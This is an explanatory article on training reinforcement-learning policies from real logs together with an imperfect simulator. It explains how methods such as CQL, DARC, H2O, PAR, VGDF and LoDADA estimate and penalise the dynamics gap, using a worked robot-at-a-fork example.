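# Training policies on real-world logs and an imperfect simulator, with penalties where the simulator is wrong

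## Why train on both real logs and a simulator known to be wrong?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to make decisions by trial and error. It acts, observes the result and a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. Doing this on a physical machine is slow, and early attempts can break things, so engineers usually take most of the experience from logs or a simulator. A real log, or offline dataset, is a fixed set of transitions recorded on the real system. A simulator computes what the system would do and can generate new experience for as long as computing time is available, but it simplifies the physics and gets some of it wrong.

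Since the early 2020s, some methods have trained policies on both real logs and an imperfect simulator. They estimate where the simulator differs from reality, then penalise or down-weight simulated experience there. They are meant to avoid the problems of training on logs alone, on the simulator alone, or on a careless mixture of the two.

### States, actions and values

*Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial by Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), gives the standard vocabulary. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as a robot's position and joint angles. An action is what the controller does in that state. Transition probabilities, which engineers call the dynamics or, loosely, the physics, give the chance of each next state after a given state and action. A policy assigns a probability to each action in each state.

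The return is the total reward a policy collects in an episode, and it is the usual score in experiments. Training algorithms mostly use a discounted return, in which a reward that arrives t steps later is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The Q-value of an action in a state is the estimated total future reward from taking that action and then following the policy.

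Algorithms estimate Q-values with the Bellman update. For a transition from state s through action a to next state s′, it moves the estimate toward a target:

Q(s, a) → r + γ × Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received and a′ is the action the policy would take next. For a fixed policy, repeating the update with the true transition probabilities leads to the true Q-values. But the target includes the estimated Q-value at s′, so an error in that estimate causes an error at s, and then at the states before it.

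### A robot at a fork

In an invented example of the problem, a robot can reach its goal by a shortcut or a detour. It gets a reward of 10 for arriving by the shortcut, 8 for arriving by the detour, and 0 if it falls. The simulator models the shortcut's surface incorrectly. The robot makes only one decision, so discounting doesn't apply.

| Route | Reward on arrival | Success in simulation | Success in reality | Simulated value | Real value |
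|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 10 | 90% | 30% | 9 | 3 |
| Detour | 8 | 95% | 95% | 7.6 | 7.6 |

A policy trained only in this simulator takes the shortcut, which has a predicted return of 9 but an actual return of 3. The simulator correctly predicts a return of 7.6 for the detour, but the policy still takes the shortcut because its predicted return is higher.

### The trouble with the log alone

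Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy only on the log, without a simulator or any further interaction. The main difficulty is distribution shift, where the trained policy reaches states and actions that the log barely contains. The 2026 survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* still lists this as a key challenge.

The error starts in the Bellman update. The next state s′ comes from the log, but the next action a′ comes from the policy being trained, and the log may contain no example of it. A neural network will still extrapolate a Q-value for that action, and some extrapolated values will be too high. Training moves the policy toward actions with high Q-values, so it selects the overestimated ones, and their values then enter the targets for earlier states. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program would try the action, get a poor reward and correct the Q-value. It can't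 try actions when it has only a fixed log. If the robot's log contained only detours, the network could value the shortcut at 12, and the log would have no data to correct that value.

Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, answers this by changing what the Q-function has to minimise. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added a term to the usual Bellman error:

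α × (average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the logged actions) + ½ × (average squared Bellman error on the log)

The first average lowers the values of actions the policy currently prefers, and the second raises the values of actions that people or machines took in the logs. The two cancel where the policy's actions match the logged ones. The constant α sets the strength of both effects.

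With a separate table entry for every state and action, each fitted value at the minimum equals its Bellman target minus α × (π/β − 1), where π is the policy's probability of the action and β is the action's frequency in the log. Suppose the robot's log contains 20% shortcuts and 80% detours, with outcomes that match the true rates, while the current policy picks each route half the time. With α = 1, the shortcut's value falls from 3 to 1.5 and the detour's rises from 7.6 to 7.975. The policy's average value is then about 4.74, below the true 5.3.

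However, the detour's estimated value is now higher than its true value, and the method can overvalue other frequently logged actions too. Kumar and colleagues proved that, for large enough α, the policy's estimated expected value at logged states is a lower bound on its true value with high probability, but they did not prove this for each action separately. Dropping the pull-up term gives a lower bound for every action, but makes the estimates much lower. The proofs also assume that every action has some chance of appearing in the log at each logged state, which is false if the log contains only detours.

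On three logs from a simulated one-legged hopper, conservative Q-learning (CQL) predicted returns between 7 and 43 points lower than its policies actually earned. A common safeguard, which trains several Q-functions and uses the lowest estimate, overestimated returns by between about 2,500 and 26 trillion points. CQL also produced a much better policy on one log of a simulated two-legged walker, with a normalised score of 79.2, compared with 0.9 for soft actor-critic, a standard online algorithm applied without protection.

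Those results date from 2020. In *H2O+*, Niu, Ji and colleagues (2023) called CQL over-conservative and pointed out that a policy that continues training online must first "unlearn" its underestimated values.

A more basic limit, which no choice of α removes, is that a log of detours has no data on how often the shortcut succeeds. A well-behaved offline method trained on that log takes the detour. This is correct in the example, but the method would also take the detour if the real shortcut succeeded 90% of the time.

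### What the simulator adds, and what it gets wrong

Widening a log's coverage, the range of states and actions it contains, costs money and sometimes damages hardware. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) reports that collecting the DROID robot dataset took 50 people at 13 institutions a year and yielded 76,000 real trajectories, while the developers of the GR00T N1 humanoid model generated 780,000 simulated ones in 11 hours. A simulator can also stage rare or dangerous situations on demand and restart after every fall.

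Real trajectories show the true consequences of actions on the actual machine, including the effects of friction, backlash and delay, and others that nobody measured or thought to model. However, they cover only a narrow range of situations. The simulator covers a wider range, but errors in its models of contact, materials and motors bias its physics. H2O, the method in *When to Trust Your Simulator* (Niu, Sharma and colleagues, 2022), builds on these complementary strengths.

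Wrong physics is one of several ways in which simulation can mislead. The dynamics gap is the difference, for a given state and action, between the simulator's and the real system's probabilities of the next state. *Physical AI* separates it from three other gaps:

- An observation gap arises when simulated sensors report something other than the real ones would, for example because a real depth camera fails on shiny surfaces.
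- A distribution gap arises when training leaves out starting positions, objects or tasks that the machine will meet.
- An objective gap arises when simulated success is not real success, as when a simulator credits an insertion that would not hold in a real fixture.

For the robot at the fork, a slippery surface missing from the simulator is a dynamics gap. Glare that makes one path look like the other in the camera image is an observation gap, which a penalty for wrong physics would not correct. The usual test for a dynamics gap is to replay the same commands in the simulator and on the hardware and compare the responses.

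A more direct approach would be to repair the simulator. Engineers calibrate its parameters against real measurements, or train across many randomised versions of the physics so that the policy does not depend on any one of them. This works well in legged locomotion, where, according to *Physical AI*, policies trained entirely in simulation, with randomised dynamics and learned motor models, now routinely transfer without real-world fine-tuning. Manipulation is harder. *Physical AI* gives the example of a robot that stalls when it pulls open an office drawer because the simulated drawer has no soft-close damper. Tuning the existing parameters cannot correct for a missing mechanism, and randomising too broadly produces overly cautious policies without fixing the failure. Methods that leave the simulator's errors in place and rely on it less where they occur make most sense in cases like this,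 or where the simulator is a black box that users cannot alter.

Such cases are common. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) observes that most existing robot systems learn entirely in a simulator or from a fixed dataset of demonstrations. Developers of driving systems have both simulators and logs from the ordinary use of vehicle fleets. Wireless networks are another candidate, since operators have good reason not to let an untrained controller experiment on live traffic. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in agents built on language models, which train with software tools that always respond immediately and correctly, then encounter timeouts and incomplete replies in deployment. The paper calls this a transition gap, which is another name for a dynamics gap.

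### Why pouring the two together fails

The simplest way to use both sources is to pool all the transitions and train as usual. Suppose the robot's log holds 100 attempts at the shortcut, 30 of them successful, and an engineer adds 900 simulated attempts, 810 of them successful. The pooled success rate is 84%, so the shortcut's value is 8.4 and the policy still takes it. The policy switches to the detour only if the pooled rate falls below 76%, which requires real attempts to make up more than about 23% of the pool. With 100 real attempts, about 330 simulated ones are enough to keep the policy on the shortcut. Simulated data take little effort to generate, so their share tends to be large, and the real attempts then have too little effect on the pooled rate to correct the simulator's error.

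In longer tasks, the Bellman update spreads the error to earlier states. If a state with no reward comes before the fork and the discount factor is 0.9, simulator training values that state at 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, but the resulting policy earns only 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from it. The robot would therefore turn down another errand worth 5 at that point. This can happen even if the simulator models the earlier state perfectly, because the update uses the overestimated value of the next state.

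Optimisation makes a simulator's errors more harmful than random errors would be. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) argues that a simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still fail on one crucial transition that a policy learns to visit repeatedly. While an error that makes an action look bad leads the policy to miss an opportunity, training exploits errors that make actions look good, because the policy learns to choose those actions.

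Their experiments support the distinction between average accuracy and accuracy where it matters. They trained simulators on data that under-represented sensitive regions, such as ground contact and joint limits, and compared ordinary fitting with a method that collects new data where the simulator's errors are large. On a simulated pendulum, the second method raised the average prediction error from 0.055 to 0.076 but lowered the error in sensitive regions from 0.178 to 0.081. This method needs new samples from the true system, which a fixed log does not provide.

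Research on "hybrid" reinforcement learning already combines fixed datasets with interactive experience. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Algorithmic Framework for Hybrid Reinforcement Learning in Tabular MDPs*, report that existing algorithms with theoretical guarantees typically assume both sources have the same dynamics. Guarantees that rely on this assumption do not cover a simulator with wrong physics.

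Wu and colleagues studied what happens when the assumption fails, but with the roles reversed, so that the fixed dataset comes from the wrong environment and the interactive experience from the right one. In a small grid world, where moves in the true environment succeed 95% of the time, they lowered the success rate in the biased source step by step from 85% to 15%. An algorithm that pooled the data without allowing for bias got worse quickly, and a larger biased dataset could make it significantly worse. Their own algorithm stayed stable because it lowers the pooled estimate by an amount that grows with the dynamics gap and with the biased data's share of the samples, the same share that determines the robot's choice above.

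That allowance requires an upper bound on the gap. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier result showing that, in one-step problems, no method without some prior knowledge of the bias can guarantee that adding biased data beats ignoring it. They study a setting with fresh real experience, but prior knowledge is also needed with a log and a simulator, where it has to come from the log. H2O, among others, estimates the gap by comparing the two sources. It then applies a gap penalty, which reduces value more where the estimated gap is larger, and reweighting, which makes simulated transitions count for less when they are unlikely in reality.

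The simulator can be checked against the log only where the log contains real data. If the robot's log includes shortcut attempts, the shortcut is a contradicted region, meaning real data exist there and disagree with the simulator. If the log contains only detours, the shortcut is an unchecked region, meaning the simulator can visit it but the log has no data there. The shortcut's simulated value is 9 and its true value is 3 in both cases, but only the first log contains evidence of the error.

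### Three things that "cautious" can mean

Papers in this field often describe their policies as conservative or cautious, and the words cover three different properties.

Cautious valuation means never estimating an action's value above its true value. For the shortcut, any estimate of 3 or less is cautious. Avoidance means that the deployed policy keeps out of regions where the simulator is wrong or unchecked, as when the robot takes the detour. Safe conduct means that the policy chooses low-risk actions once it is inside such a region. A robot that ends up on the shortcut, for example by missing the turn, might slow down and shorten its steps, or it might keep walking as it learned to on the simulator's better surface.

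A penalty can keep the robot off the shortcut without keeping value estimates at or below the true values, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a penalty cuts the shortcut's estimated value from 9 to 5 and leaves the detour's at 7.6. The robot avoids the shortcut, although 5 is still well above the shortcut's true value. Now suppose an excessive penalty puts the shortcut at 3 and the detour at 2. Neither estimate exceeds the true value, but the robot takes the shortcut. The robot's choice depends on which route has the higher penalised value, and a bound on each value does not determine that.

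The theory covers safe behaviour even less. CQL's guarantee applies to average values at states in the log, and Kumar and colleagues noted that a policy may still meet unfamiliar states once it is running. In those states, the policy's behaviour depends on which actions it ranks highest, so a penalty that lowers the value of every action equally doesn't change what it does.

Valuation, avoidance and safe conduct need separate measurements. Comparing predicted values with earned returns tests valuation, and counting visits to the doubtful regions tests avoidance. To test safe conduct, an experimenter has to start the policy inside such a region and record what it does. Most experiments report average return, which mixes all three with skill at the task. For example, a robot that always takes the detour earns 7.6, but we can't tell from that return how it would walk on the shortcut.

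## How can one tell where the simulator is wrong?

Finding a simulator's errors from a log requires the dynamics ratio, which is the real probability of a next state divided by the simulator's probability of it. A ratio of 1 means the two probabilities are equal. A ratio near 0 means the next state is much more likely in the simulator than in reality.

Counting logged outcomes is enough to estimate the ratio for the robot at the fork. If 30 of 100 logged shortcut attempts succeeded, the ratio is 0.3/0.9 = 1/3 for success and 0.7/0.1 = 7 for a fall. Counting fails on most machines because their states are continuous. A walking robot practically never returns to exactly the same joint angles and velocities, so the log holds only one outcome for each state and action, which isn't enough to estimate a frequency.

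An engineer could instead fit a model of the real physics to the log and compute the probabilities from it, but such models are hard to learn when a state has many dimensions. *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2020) introduces DARC (domain adaptation with rewards from classifiers), which uses two classifiers to estimate the ratio without such a model. On a simulated four-legged robot whose state has 111 dimensions, DARC did well, while two methods that learn a dynamics model did poorly.

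### Two classifiers and Bayes' rule

Each classifier outputs the probability that its input came from the real system rather than the simulator. The transition classifier receives a state, an action and the next state, while the visit classifier receives only the state and action. Both train on labelled examples from the two sources, and with enough data their outputs approach the true probabilities.

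Bayes' rule splits the transition classifier's odds into two factors:

p(real | s, a, s′) / p(sim | s, a, s′) = [P_real(s′ | s, a) / P_sim(s′ | s, a)] × [p(s, a | real) p(real) / (p(s, a | sim) p(sim))]

The left bracket is the dynamics ratio. The right bracket contains no physics. It depends only on how often each source visits this state and action, and on how many transitions each source supplies. The visit classifier's odds equal exactly this bracket:

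p(real | s, a) / p(sim | s, a) = p(s, a | real) p(real) / (p(s, a | sim) p(sim))

Dividing one equation by the other leaves

dynamics ratio = transition odds / visit odds

No term on the right-hand side requires a model of the physics. If the next state adds no information about whether a transition came from the real-world logs or the simulator, the two odds are equal, so the ratio is 1.

In the earlier pooling example, the simulator ran the shortcut nine times as often as the log contains it:

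| Outcome | Logged | Simulated | Transition odds | Visit odds | Dynamics ratio | Simulated-to-real ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 30 | 810 | 1/27 | 1/9 | 1/3 | 3 |
| Fall | 70 | 90 | 7/9 | 1/9 | 7 | 1/7 |

With only 100 simulated attempts, the transition odds would be 1/3 and 7, and the visit odds would be 1, but the ratios in the last two columns would not change.

### Why the visit classifier matters

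Without the visit classifier, the same data would make success look 27 times as likely in simulation as in reality, when the correct figure is 3. The simulator would also look wrong in places where it is right. If the log holds 100 detours and the simulator has run 900, the transition odds are 1/9 for both arrivals and falls, so the transition classifier alone would show a ninefold discrepancy on a route that the simulator models perfectly. The error would also grow during training, because the policy visits some states increasingly often in the simulator while the log stays the same. A penalty based on the transition classifier alone would therefore fall on the states the policy currently visits most.

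Eysenbach and colleagues trained a seven-jointed robot arm using DARC without its visit classifier. One of the arm's joints worked in the source simulator but not in the target environment, a second simulation that stood in for reality. This version of DARC did considerably worse than the full method, and results on their other tasks also suggested that removing the classifier hurts performance.

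Leaving the action out of the classifier, as an earlier method called MATL (mutual alignment transfer learning) does, causes a different failure. Eysenbach and colleagues compared MATL with DARC in a grid world where "up" and "down" had swapped effects in one state. They collected the data with a random policy, so each next state was equally common with or without the swap, and only the pairing of actions with next states revealed it. DARC solved the task in 80% of trials, while MATL never solved it.

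### From ratios to a single gap

The dynamics ratio belongs to one outcome, but a penalty on an action needs one number for the action. H2O uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the simulated-to-real ratio over the next states that the simulator produces:

u(s, a) = average over simulated s′ of ln [P_sim(s′ | s, a) / P_real(s′ | s, a)]

For the shortcut this is 0.9 ln 3 + 0.1 ln(1/7), or about 0.79. For the detour it is 0.

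The gap is averaged over simulated outcomes, so real outcomes that the simulator never produces affect it only indirectly. If the simulator had no falls, the shortcut's gap would be ln(1/0.3), about 1.2, all of it because simulated successes were too common. DARC's theory excludes this case by assuming that the simulator can produce every transition that can happen in reality. DARC still worked on one task that broke this assumption, in which a running robot could hit an obstacle that existed only in the target environment.

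The KL divergence also doesn't distinguish errors that make an action look good from errors that make it look bad. If the two success rates were swapped, so that the shortcut succeeded 30% of the time in the simulator and 90% in reality, the gap would be 0.3 ln(1/3) + 0.7 ln 7, or about 1.03, which is larger than before. A penalty that grows with the gap would therefore lower the value of a route that the simulator already undervalues.

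One could also average over real next states instead of simulated ones. Niu and colleagues tried this in 2022, using next states from a dynamics model they fitted to the log. They tested it on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with gravity doubled in the training simulator. The extra model brought no improvement, with returns of 7,065, 6,476 and 4,709 on three logs, against 7,085, 6,813 and 4,707 for standard H2O.

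### Errors from a small log

The figure of 0.79 depends on exact frequencies. Suppose the log holds only ten shortcut attempts and six succeeded. If the true success rate is 30%, the chance of exactly six successes is about 4%. The estimated gap becomes 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), about 0.23, so the simulator looks much more accurate than it is. If none of the ten succeeded, which has a chance of about 3%, the gap estimated from the counts is infinite.

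A neural network can also memorise a small log. It may then label the logged transitions as real and nearly everything else as simulated, even where the simulator is accurate. Eysenbach and colleagues usually collected one target transition for every ten simulated ones, and they added random noise to the classifiers' inputs to make memorising harder. When they varied the noise on the robot-arm task, DARC did poorly with little or no noise, probably because the classifiers overfitted. It also did poorly with too much, probably because the noise hid real differences. They used a standard deviation of 1 in all their experiments and did not tune it. An engineer with a fixed log can't find the best noise level by trying the resulting policies on the real machine.

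H2O needs a fairly large log. Niu and colleagues cut a HalfCheetah log in steps from 100,000 transitions to 10,000. H2O's performance held steady between 90,000 and 60,000. It beat CQL, which used the log alone, when the log had more than 50,000 transitions, but could do worse than CQL at 40,000 or fewer. They attribute this to unreliable gap estimates, but a smaller log also gives the policy less real experience to learn from, and the test doesn't separate the two effects.

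### The approximations in H2O

H2O needs several simulated next states for the same state and action to compute the average in u(s, a), but an ordinary simulation run supplies only one. Niu and colleagues treat the simulator as a black box that can't repeat a step, so they draw ten next states from a Gaussian centred on the simulator's output, with the same covariance as all the states in the log.

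That covariance describes how much states vary over the whole log, which is usually far more than the next state varies after one particular action. Suppose a robot's speed has a standard deviation of 2 m/s across the log but changes by only 0.05 m/s in one control step. A sample one standard deviation from the simulator's prediction then differs from it by as much as the speed changes in 40 steps. Neither the log nor the simulator's data contains transitions like that, so the classifiers have to extrapolate, and the estimated gap depends partly on how they do so. Niu and colleagues found the treatment "highly effective" in their experiments, but listed gap measures that need no approximation as future work.

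Many simulators can repeat a step. In *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates*, Hemo, Sefi and colleagues (2026) reset the simulator to each logged state, apply the logged action and record the simulated next state. This compares real and simulated outcomes directly, without a classifier, but only for states and actions in the log. They point out that resetting is straightforward in MuJoCo, the physics engine used in H2O's main experiments. With such a simulator, H2O could sample its ten next states from the simulator itself instead of from the Gaussian.

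H2O also limits the estimated ratio. As in DARC, the transition classifier's scores are the sum of its own network's outputs and the visit classifier's scores. Subtracting the visit classifier's log-odds cancels the visit classifier's contribution, so the log ratio depends only on the transition network's outputs. H2O squashes each of that network's two outputs, one for "real" and one for "simulated", to between −2 and 2. Their difference stays between −4 and 4, so the estimated ratio stays between about 1/55 and 55 (e⁻⁴ and e⁴).

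The cap therefore treats impossible events like rare ones. Suppose the shortcut never succeeds in reality, but the simulator gives it a 90% chance. The true KL divergence is infinite, but with the cap it is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 ln(0.1/1), or about 3.37. A shortcut that succeeds once in 60 attempts gets almost the same value. The cap prevents a single overconfident classification from producing an enormous gap like the one counting produced after ten failures out of ten. The drawback is that a ratio near 55 can mean anything from "rare" to "never".

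The ratio is unavoidably limited as a measure of simulator error when the physics is nearly deterministic. Hemo and colleagues note that if the simulator and reality each have only one possible next state and the two differ, the ratio is zero or infinite, whether the states are a millimetre or a metre apart. Finite estimates then come from noise, squashing, or the limited precision of the networks. For example, if Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ blurs two deterministic next states a distance d apart, the KL divergence between them is d²/(2σ²). With σ = 1, a discrepancy of 0.1 gives a gap of 0.005 and a discrepancy of 2 gives a gap of 2. Halving σ makes both gaps four times as large, so the size of an estimated gap depends partly on the designer's choices. Eysenbach and colleagues wrote that DARC's main limitation is that it needs a sufficiently random simulator, and suggested adding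 noise to the simulator's dynamics.

Niu and colleagues tested whether H2O's estimate tracks a known error. They altered the HalfCheetah simulator to distort actions more at higher running speeds, then plotted the estimated gap at several points in training. The estimates were higher for fast running only in the later part of training, so before then the penalty doesn't reliably fall where the simulator is worst.

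### Mismatch in a learned representation

Some methods avoid probability ratios. PAR (2024) trains two encoders on real transitions only. The first turns a state into a list of numbers, called a representation. The second takes that representation and an action and predicts the representation of the next state. PAR applies both encoders to simulated transitions and uses the squared prediction error as its measure of the gap between the simulator and reality. This error stays finite when the physics is deterministic, and it grows with the size of the discrepancy.

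However, PAR predicts a single point, so it also counts ordinary randomness as error. Suppose the encoder represents success on the shortcut as 1 and a fall as 0. The best single prediction from real data is 0.3, which is off by 0.7 for a success and 0.3 for a fall. The faulty simulator, with 90% successes, gets an average squared error of 0.9 × 0.49 + 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.45. A perfect simulator, with 30% successes, would still get 0.21, while the correctly simulated detour gets about 0.05. The measure would rank these three cases sensibly, but it penalises a perfectly modelled shortcut four times as heavily as a perfectly modelled detour, only because the shortcut's outcome is less predictable.

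*DADiff* (2026) tested this weakness by adding noise to the actions of a hopper with broken joints and a walker with a broken foot. PAR's performance fell significantly as the noise increased, but the performance of *DADiff*'s own diffusion-based method did not. The paper attributes the drop to PAR's assumption that each state-action pair corresponds to exactly one representation of the next state.

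### Disagreement about value

A difference in physics matters to a policy only if it changes the reward the policy can get. *Cross-Domain Policy Adaptation via Value-Guided Data Filtering* (VGDF; Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) therefore compares the values of next states instead of their probabilities. VGDF trains several models of the real dynamics on real transitions. For each simulated transition, every model predicts the real system's next state, and the current Q-function assigns a value to each prediction. VGDF then fits a normal distribution to these values and computes the likelihood of the simulated next state's value under it. It keeps the 25% of each simulated batch with the highest likelihoods for training.

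Suppose the simulator always puts the robot on the left side of the detour, while the real robot always drifts to the right, and both sides lead to the goal equally well. The classifiers could separate simulated from real data perfectly, so they would give a very large gap. VGDF would compute no difference in value on the detour but a large one on the shortcut, because a simulated success there is worth 10 and a real attempt is worth 3 on average.

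Xu and colleagues showed the practical effect in a grid world. The simulated and target mazes had different layouts, and the best route through the target maze passed through a few places where they differed. DARC penalised moves in those places so heavily that its policy stayed stuck in a room. VGDF found the route to the goal because the next states in the two mazes, though different, had similar values.

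Two bounds limit how far a policy's real return can fall below its simulated return. The first multiplies the average difference between simulated and real next-state probabilities by the largest one-step reward and by 2γ/(1 − γ)², which is 19,800 for γ = 0.99. The second multiplies the average difference in next-state value by γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 for the same γ. Values can reach 100 times the largest reward, so the second bound is much tighter only where the next states differ but are worth about the same.

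VGDF depends on the Q-function that it is helping to train. If that function overvalues a wrong next state, a harmful transition can look harmless. VGDF also keeps a fixed 25% of each batch, even when every transition in it is wrong or every one is right. Finally, it needs a usable model of the real dynamics, a requirement DARC was designed to avoid.

*ODRL* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared DARC, PAR and VGDF on a common benchmark, with a million steps in the source simulator and 100,000 in an altered simulator that stood in for reality. PAR did best on walking and running robots, with VGDF about level. Both failed on tasks with a robotic hand, where only DARC and a method that weights simulated data by a classifier's estimates did comparatively well. PAR often severely overestimated values on the hand tasks, and Lyu and colleagues suggest that VGDF failed because the hand's dynamics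 are hard to model. No method made meaningful progress in the mazes. These results are for whole algorithms, which differ in more than their gap measure, but they suggest that no measure is best everywhere.

### Learned models and latent spaces

A residual model predicts the correction that turns the simulator's next state into the real one. Unlike a KL divergence, it gives the direction of the error, such as the real robot ending up two centimetres lower or turning more slowly. Training it requires matched pairs of real and simulated next states, which the reset procedure above can supply. A model that predicts only the average correction handles random outcomes poorly, as PAR does. It would predict 0.6 fewer successes per attempt at the shortcut, although each attempt either succeeds or fails.

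*MOBODY* (2025) instead learns the real dynamics from both the logs and the simulator, using representations designed to account for the difference between them. A model trained on the combined data without these representations did significantly worse, so pooling the data is a problem for learning dynamics as well as values.

*Revealing the Challenges of Sim-to-Real Transfer in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lin and Sun, 2025) compares the real and simulated environments in a shared latent space, a learned space of hidden variables. Separate encoders map real and simulated observations into this space, and another network maps the real encodings onto the simulated ones. This network starts as the identity, so it initially leaves the real encodings unchanged. The gap between the environments is measured as the average distance that training shifts the network's outputs for the logged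 observations.

They changed HalfCheetah's gravity, torso length or thigh length by factors from 1.05 to 2. The measured distance generally rose with the size of the change, but not always. On one log, lengthening the thigh by 5% gave a distance of 13.4, lengthening it by 10% gave 0.8, and doubling it gave 385. The distance was also a poor predictor of how much a change reduced a policy's return. On the same log, doubling gravity gave a distance of only 20.7, but it cut the return of a policy trained in the standard environment from 11,810 to 1,693. Doubling the thigh length, despite its distance of 385, cut the return only to 4,006.

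Lin and Sun conclude that the log's distribution also strongly affects the result. For the same simulators, distances were larger on a log from a single medium-quality policy than on one recorded while such a policy was learning. The averaged distance is also one number for the whole simulator, so it can't determine which simulated actions to penalise.

### Estimating the gap region by region

A simulator may be accurate while a robot's foot is in the air and wrong when it touches the ground. Xia, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that one classifier for the whole state space is hard to train on little real data and can miss such local differences. Their method, LoDADA, groups the logged next states into clusters and assigns each simulated transition to the nearest one. It drops simulated transitions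 that are far from every cluster, because the log contains nothing to compare them with. A separate classifier in each cluster then estimates a local KL divergence, and LoDADA keeps 90% of the simulated transitions where that estimate is low, 80% where it is medium and 70% where it is high.

Xia and colleagues used a fixed dataset of a million simulated transitions and a target log of 5,000, so with 50 clusters, each has an average of 100 logged transitions. They found that 30 or 50 clusters worked better than 10, which mix regions with different errors, or 100, which leave too little data in each. Performance stayed fairly stable when they removed up to half of the target log, and dropped more noticeably when only 10% to 20% remained.

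To test local errors directly, they divided next states into 15 regions and added different amounts of noise to different groups of regions. LoDADA's total score was 29.3% higher than the next-best method's, which matches individual transitions by optimal transport. However, they drew the regions by clustering next states with the same algorithm LoDADA uses, so the test suited the method. Keeping the policy close to the logged behaviour also contributes to LoDADA's score, but replacing the local classifiers with a simple distance lowered the overall result, so the gap estimates seem to help.

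The local estimate lacks part of the correction that DARC's visit classifier provides. Within a cluster, LoDADA's classifier compares states and actions that lead to similar next states, and it adjusts only for the total amount of data from each source. Suppose both routes at the fork end in the same arrival state. The log holds 100 attempts at each route, while a perfect simulator has run 900 attempts at the shortcut and 100 at the detour. Shortcuts make up 24% of the logged arrivals (30 of 125) but 74% of the simulated ones (270 of 365). LoDADA's formula gives a gap of about 0.55, although the physics is identical. In Xia and colleagues' main experiments, medium-quality policies collected both datasets, which probably kept this effect small. It would be larger with a live simulator, where the policy in training can come to behave very differently from the log.

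## What does subtracting the gap from the reward achieve?

The simplest use of an estimated dynamics ratio is to change the reward on simulated transitions and leave the rest of the training algorithm alone. DARC, the 2020 method in which Eysenbach and colleagues introduced the two classifiers, adds this correction to the reward of each simulated transition:

Δr = ln P_real(s′ | s, a) − ln P_sim(s′ | s, a)

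The correction is the logarithm of the dynamics ratio. For the robot at the fork, it subtracts ln 3, or 1.10, from the reward for a simulated success on the shortcut, because successes are three times as common in the simulator as in reality. It adds ln 7, or 1.95, to the reward for a simulated fall, because falls are seven times as common in reality as in the simulator. Since 90% of simulated attempts succeed, the average correction is −0.79, the negative of the shortcut's KL divergence. DARC therefore subtracts the dynamics gap from the reward on average, and later gap penalties developed from this method.

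### Deriving the correction

A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one episode. The derivation begins with a distribution of desired trajectories in the real system:

p(trajectory) ∝ p(first state) × product of P_real(s′ | s, a) × exp(total reward)

A trajectory scores highly here if real physics makes it likely and it collects a lot of reward. In the simulator, a policy π produces trajectories with a different distribution:

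q(trajectory) = p(first state) × product of P_sim(s′ | s, a) × π(a | s)

DARC looks for the policy that brings q as close as possible to p, as measured by the KL divergence, the average of ln q − ln p over simulated trajectories. The first-state terms cancel, which leaves

KL divergence = constant − average over simulated trajectories of the sum of [r + Δr − ln π(a | s)]

Minimising the divergence therefore means maximising the corrected reward r + Δr plus an entropy bonus, −ln π(a | s), which rewards the policy for keeping its choices random. Standard maximum-entropy algorithms such as soft actor-critic already include this bonus, so DARC only changes the reward. If the simulator is correct, Δr is zero and DARC reduces to the standard algorithm.

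In each training iteration, DARC runs the current policy in the simulator, occasionally takes a step in the target environment, updates the two classifiers on both sets of transitions, and trains the policy on the simulated transitions with their corrected rewards. The target transitions train only the classifiers, so DARC doesn't need rewards from the target environment. It does need fresh target data, which it collects with the current policy. Unlike training on a fixed log, this keeps giving the classifiers real examples from the states the policy has started to visit.

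### A missing wall and a steady wind

Eysenbach and colleagues first tested DARC in a small gridworld where a wall stands between the start and the goal in the target environment but not in the simulator. Ordinary training in the simulator produces a policy that goes straight toward the goal and fails in the target. Transitions through the wall's position occur only in the simulator, so the Δr computed from the classifiers is a large penalty there, and DARC learns a policy that goes around the wall.

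In an archery task from Eysenbach and colleagues, an archer practises outdoors, where the wind usually pushes arrows to the right, and competes indoors. The reward is minus the distance from the target. The best angle is −0.8° outdoors, to compensate for the wind, and 0° indoors. When they plotted the corrected outdoor reward against the angle, it favoured the angle that works indoors.

However, they plotted the logarithm of the average of exp(corrected reward) instead of the ordinary average, which they reported gave no meaningful result. They suggested that the ordinary average may be too loose a lower bound on the plotted quantity. Their wind model points to a more specific reason. The wind shifts and spreads the arrows in the same way at every angle, so the KL divergence is about 9.4 at every angle, and subtracting it leaves −0.8° as the best choice. The exponential average works because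 it turns Δr back into the dynamics ratio, which reweights the outdoor shots to match the indoor ones.

DARC's training maximises the ordinary average return. It can steer a policy around a wall because other routes have a smaller gap, but if an error affects every action equally, subtracting the gap doesn't favour any action over another.

### The reward-scale problem

At the fork the gap does differ between routes, and the penalty still fails:

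| | Shortcut | Detour | Policy takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated value | 9 | 7.6 | Shortcut |
| After subtracting the gap | 8.21 | 7.6 | Shortcut |
| Simulated value, all rewards divided by five | 1.8 | 1.52 | Shortcut |
| After subtracting the gap | 1.01 | 1.52 | Detour |

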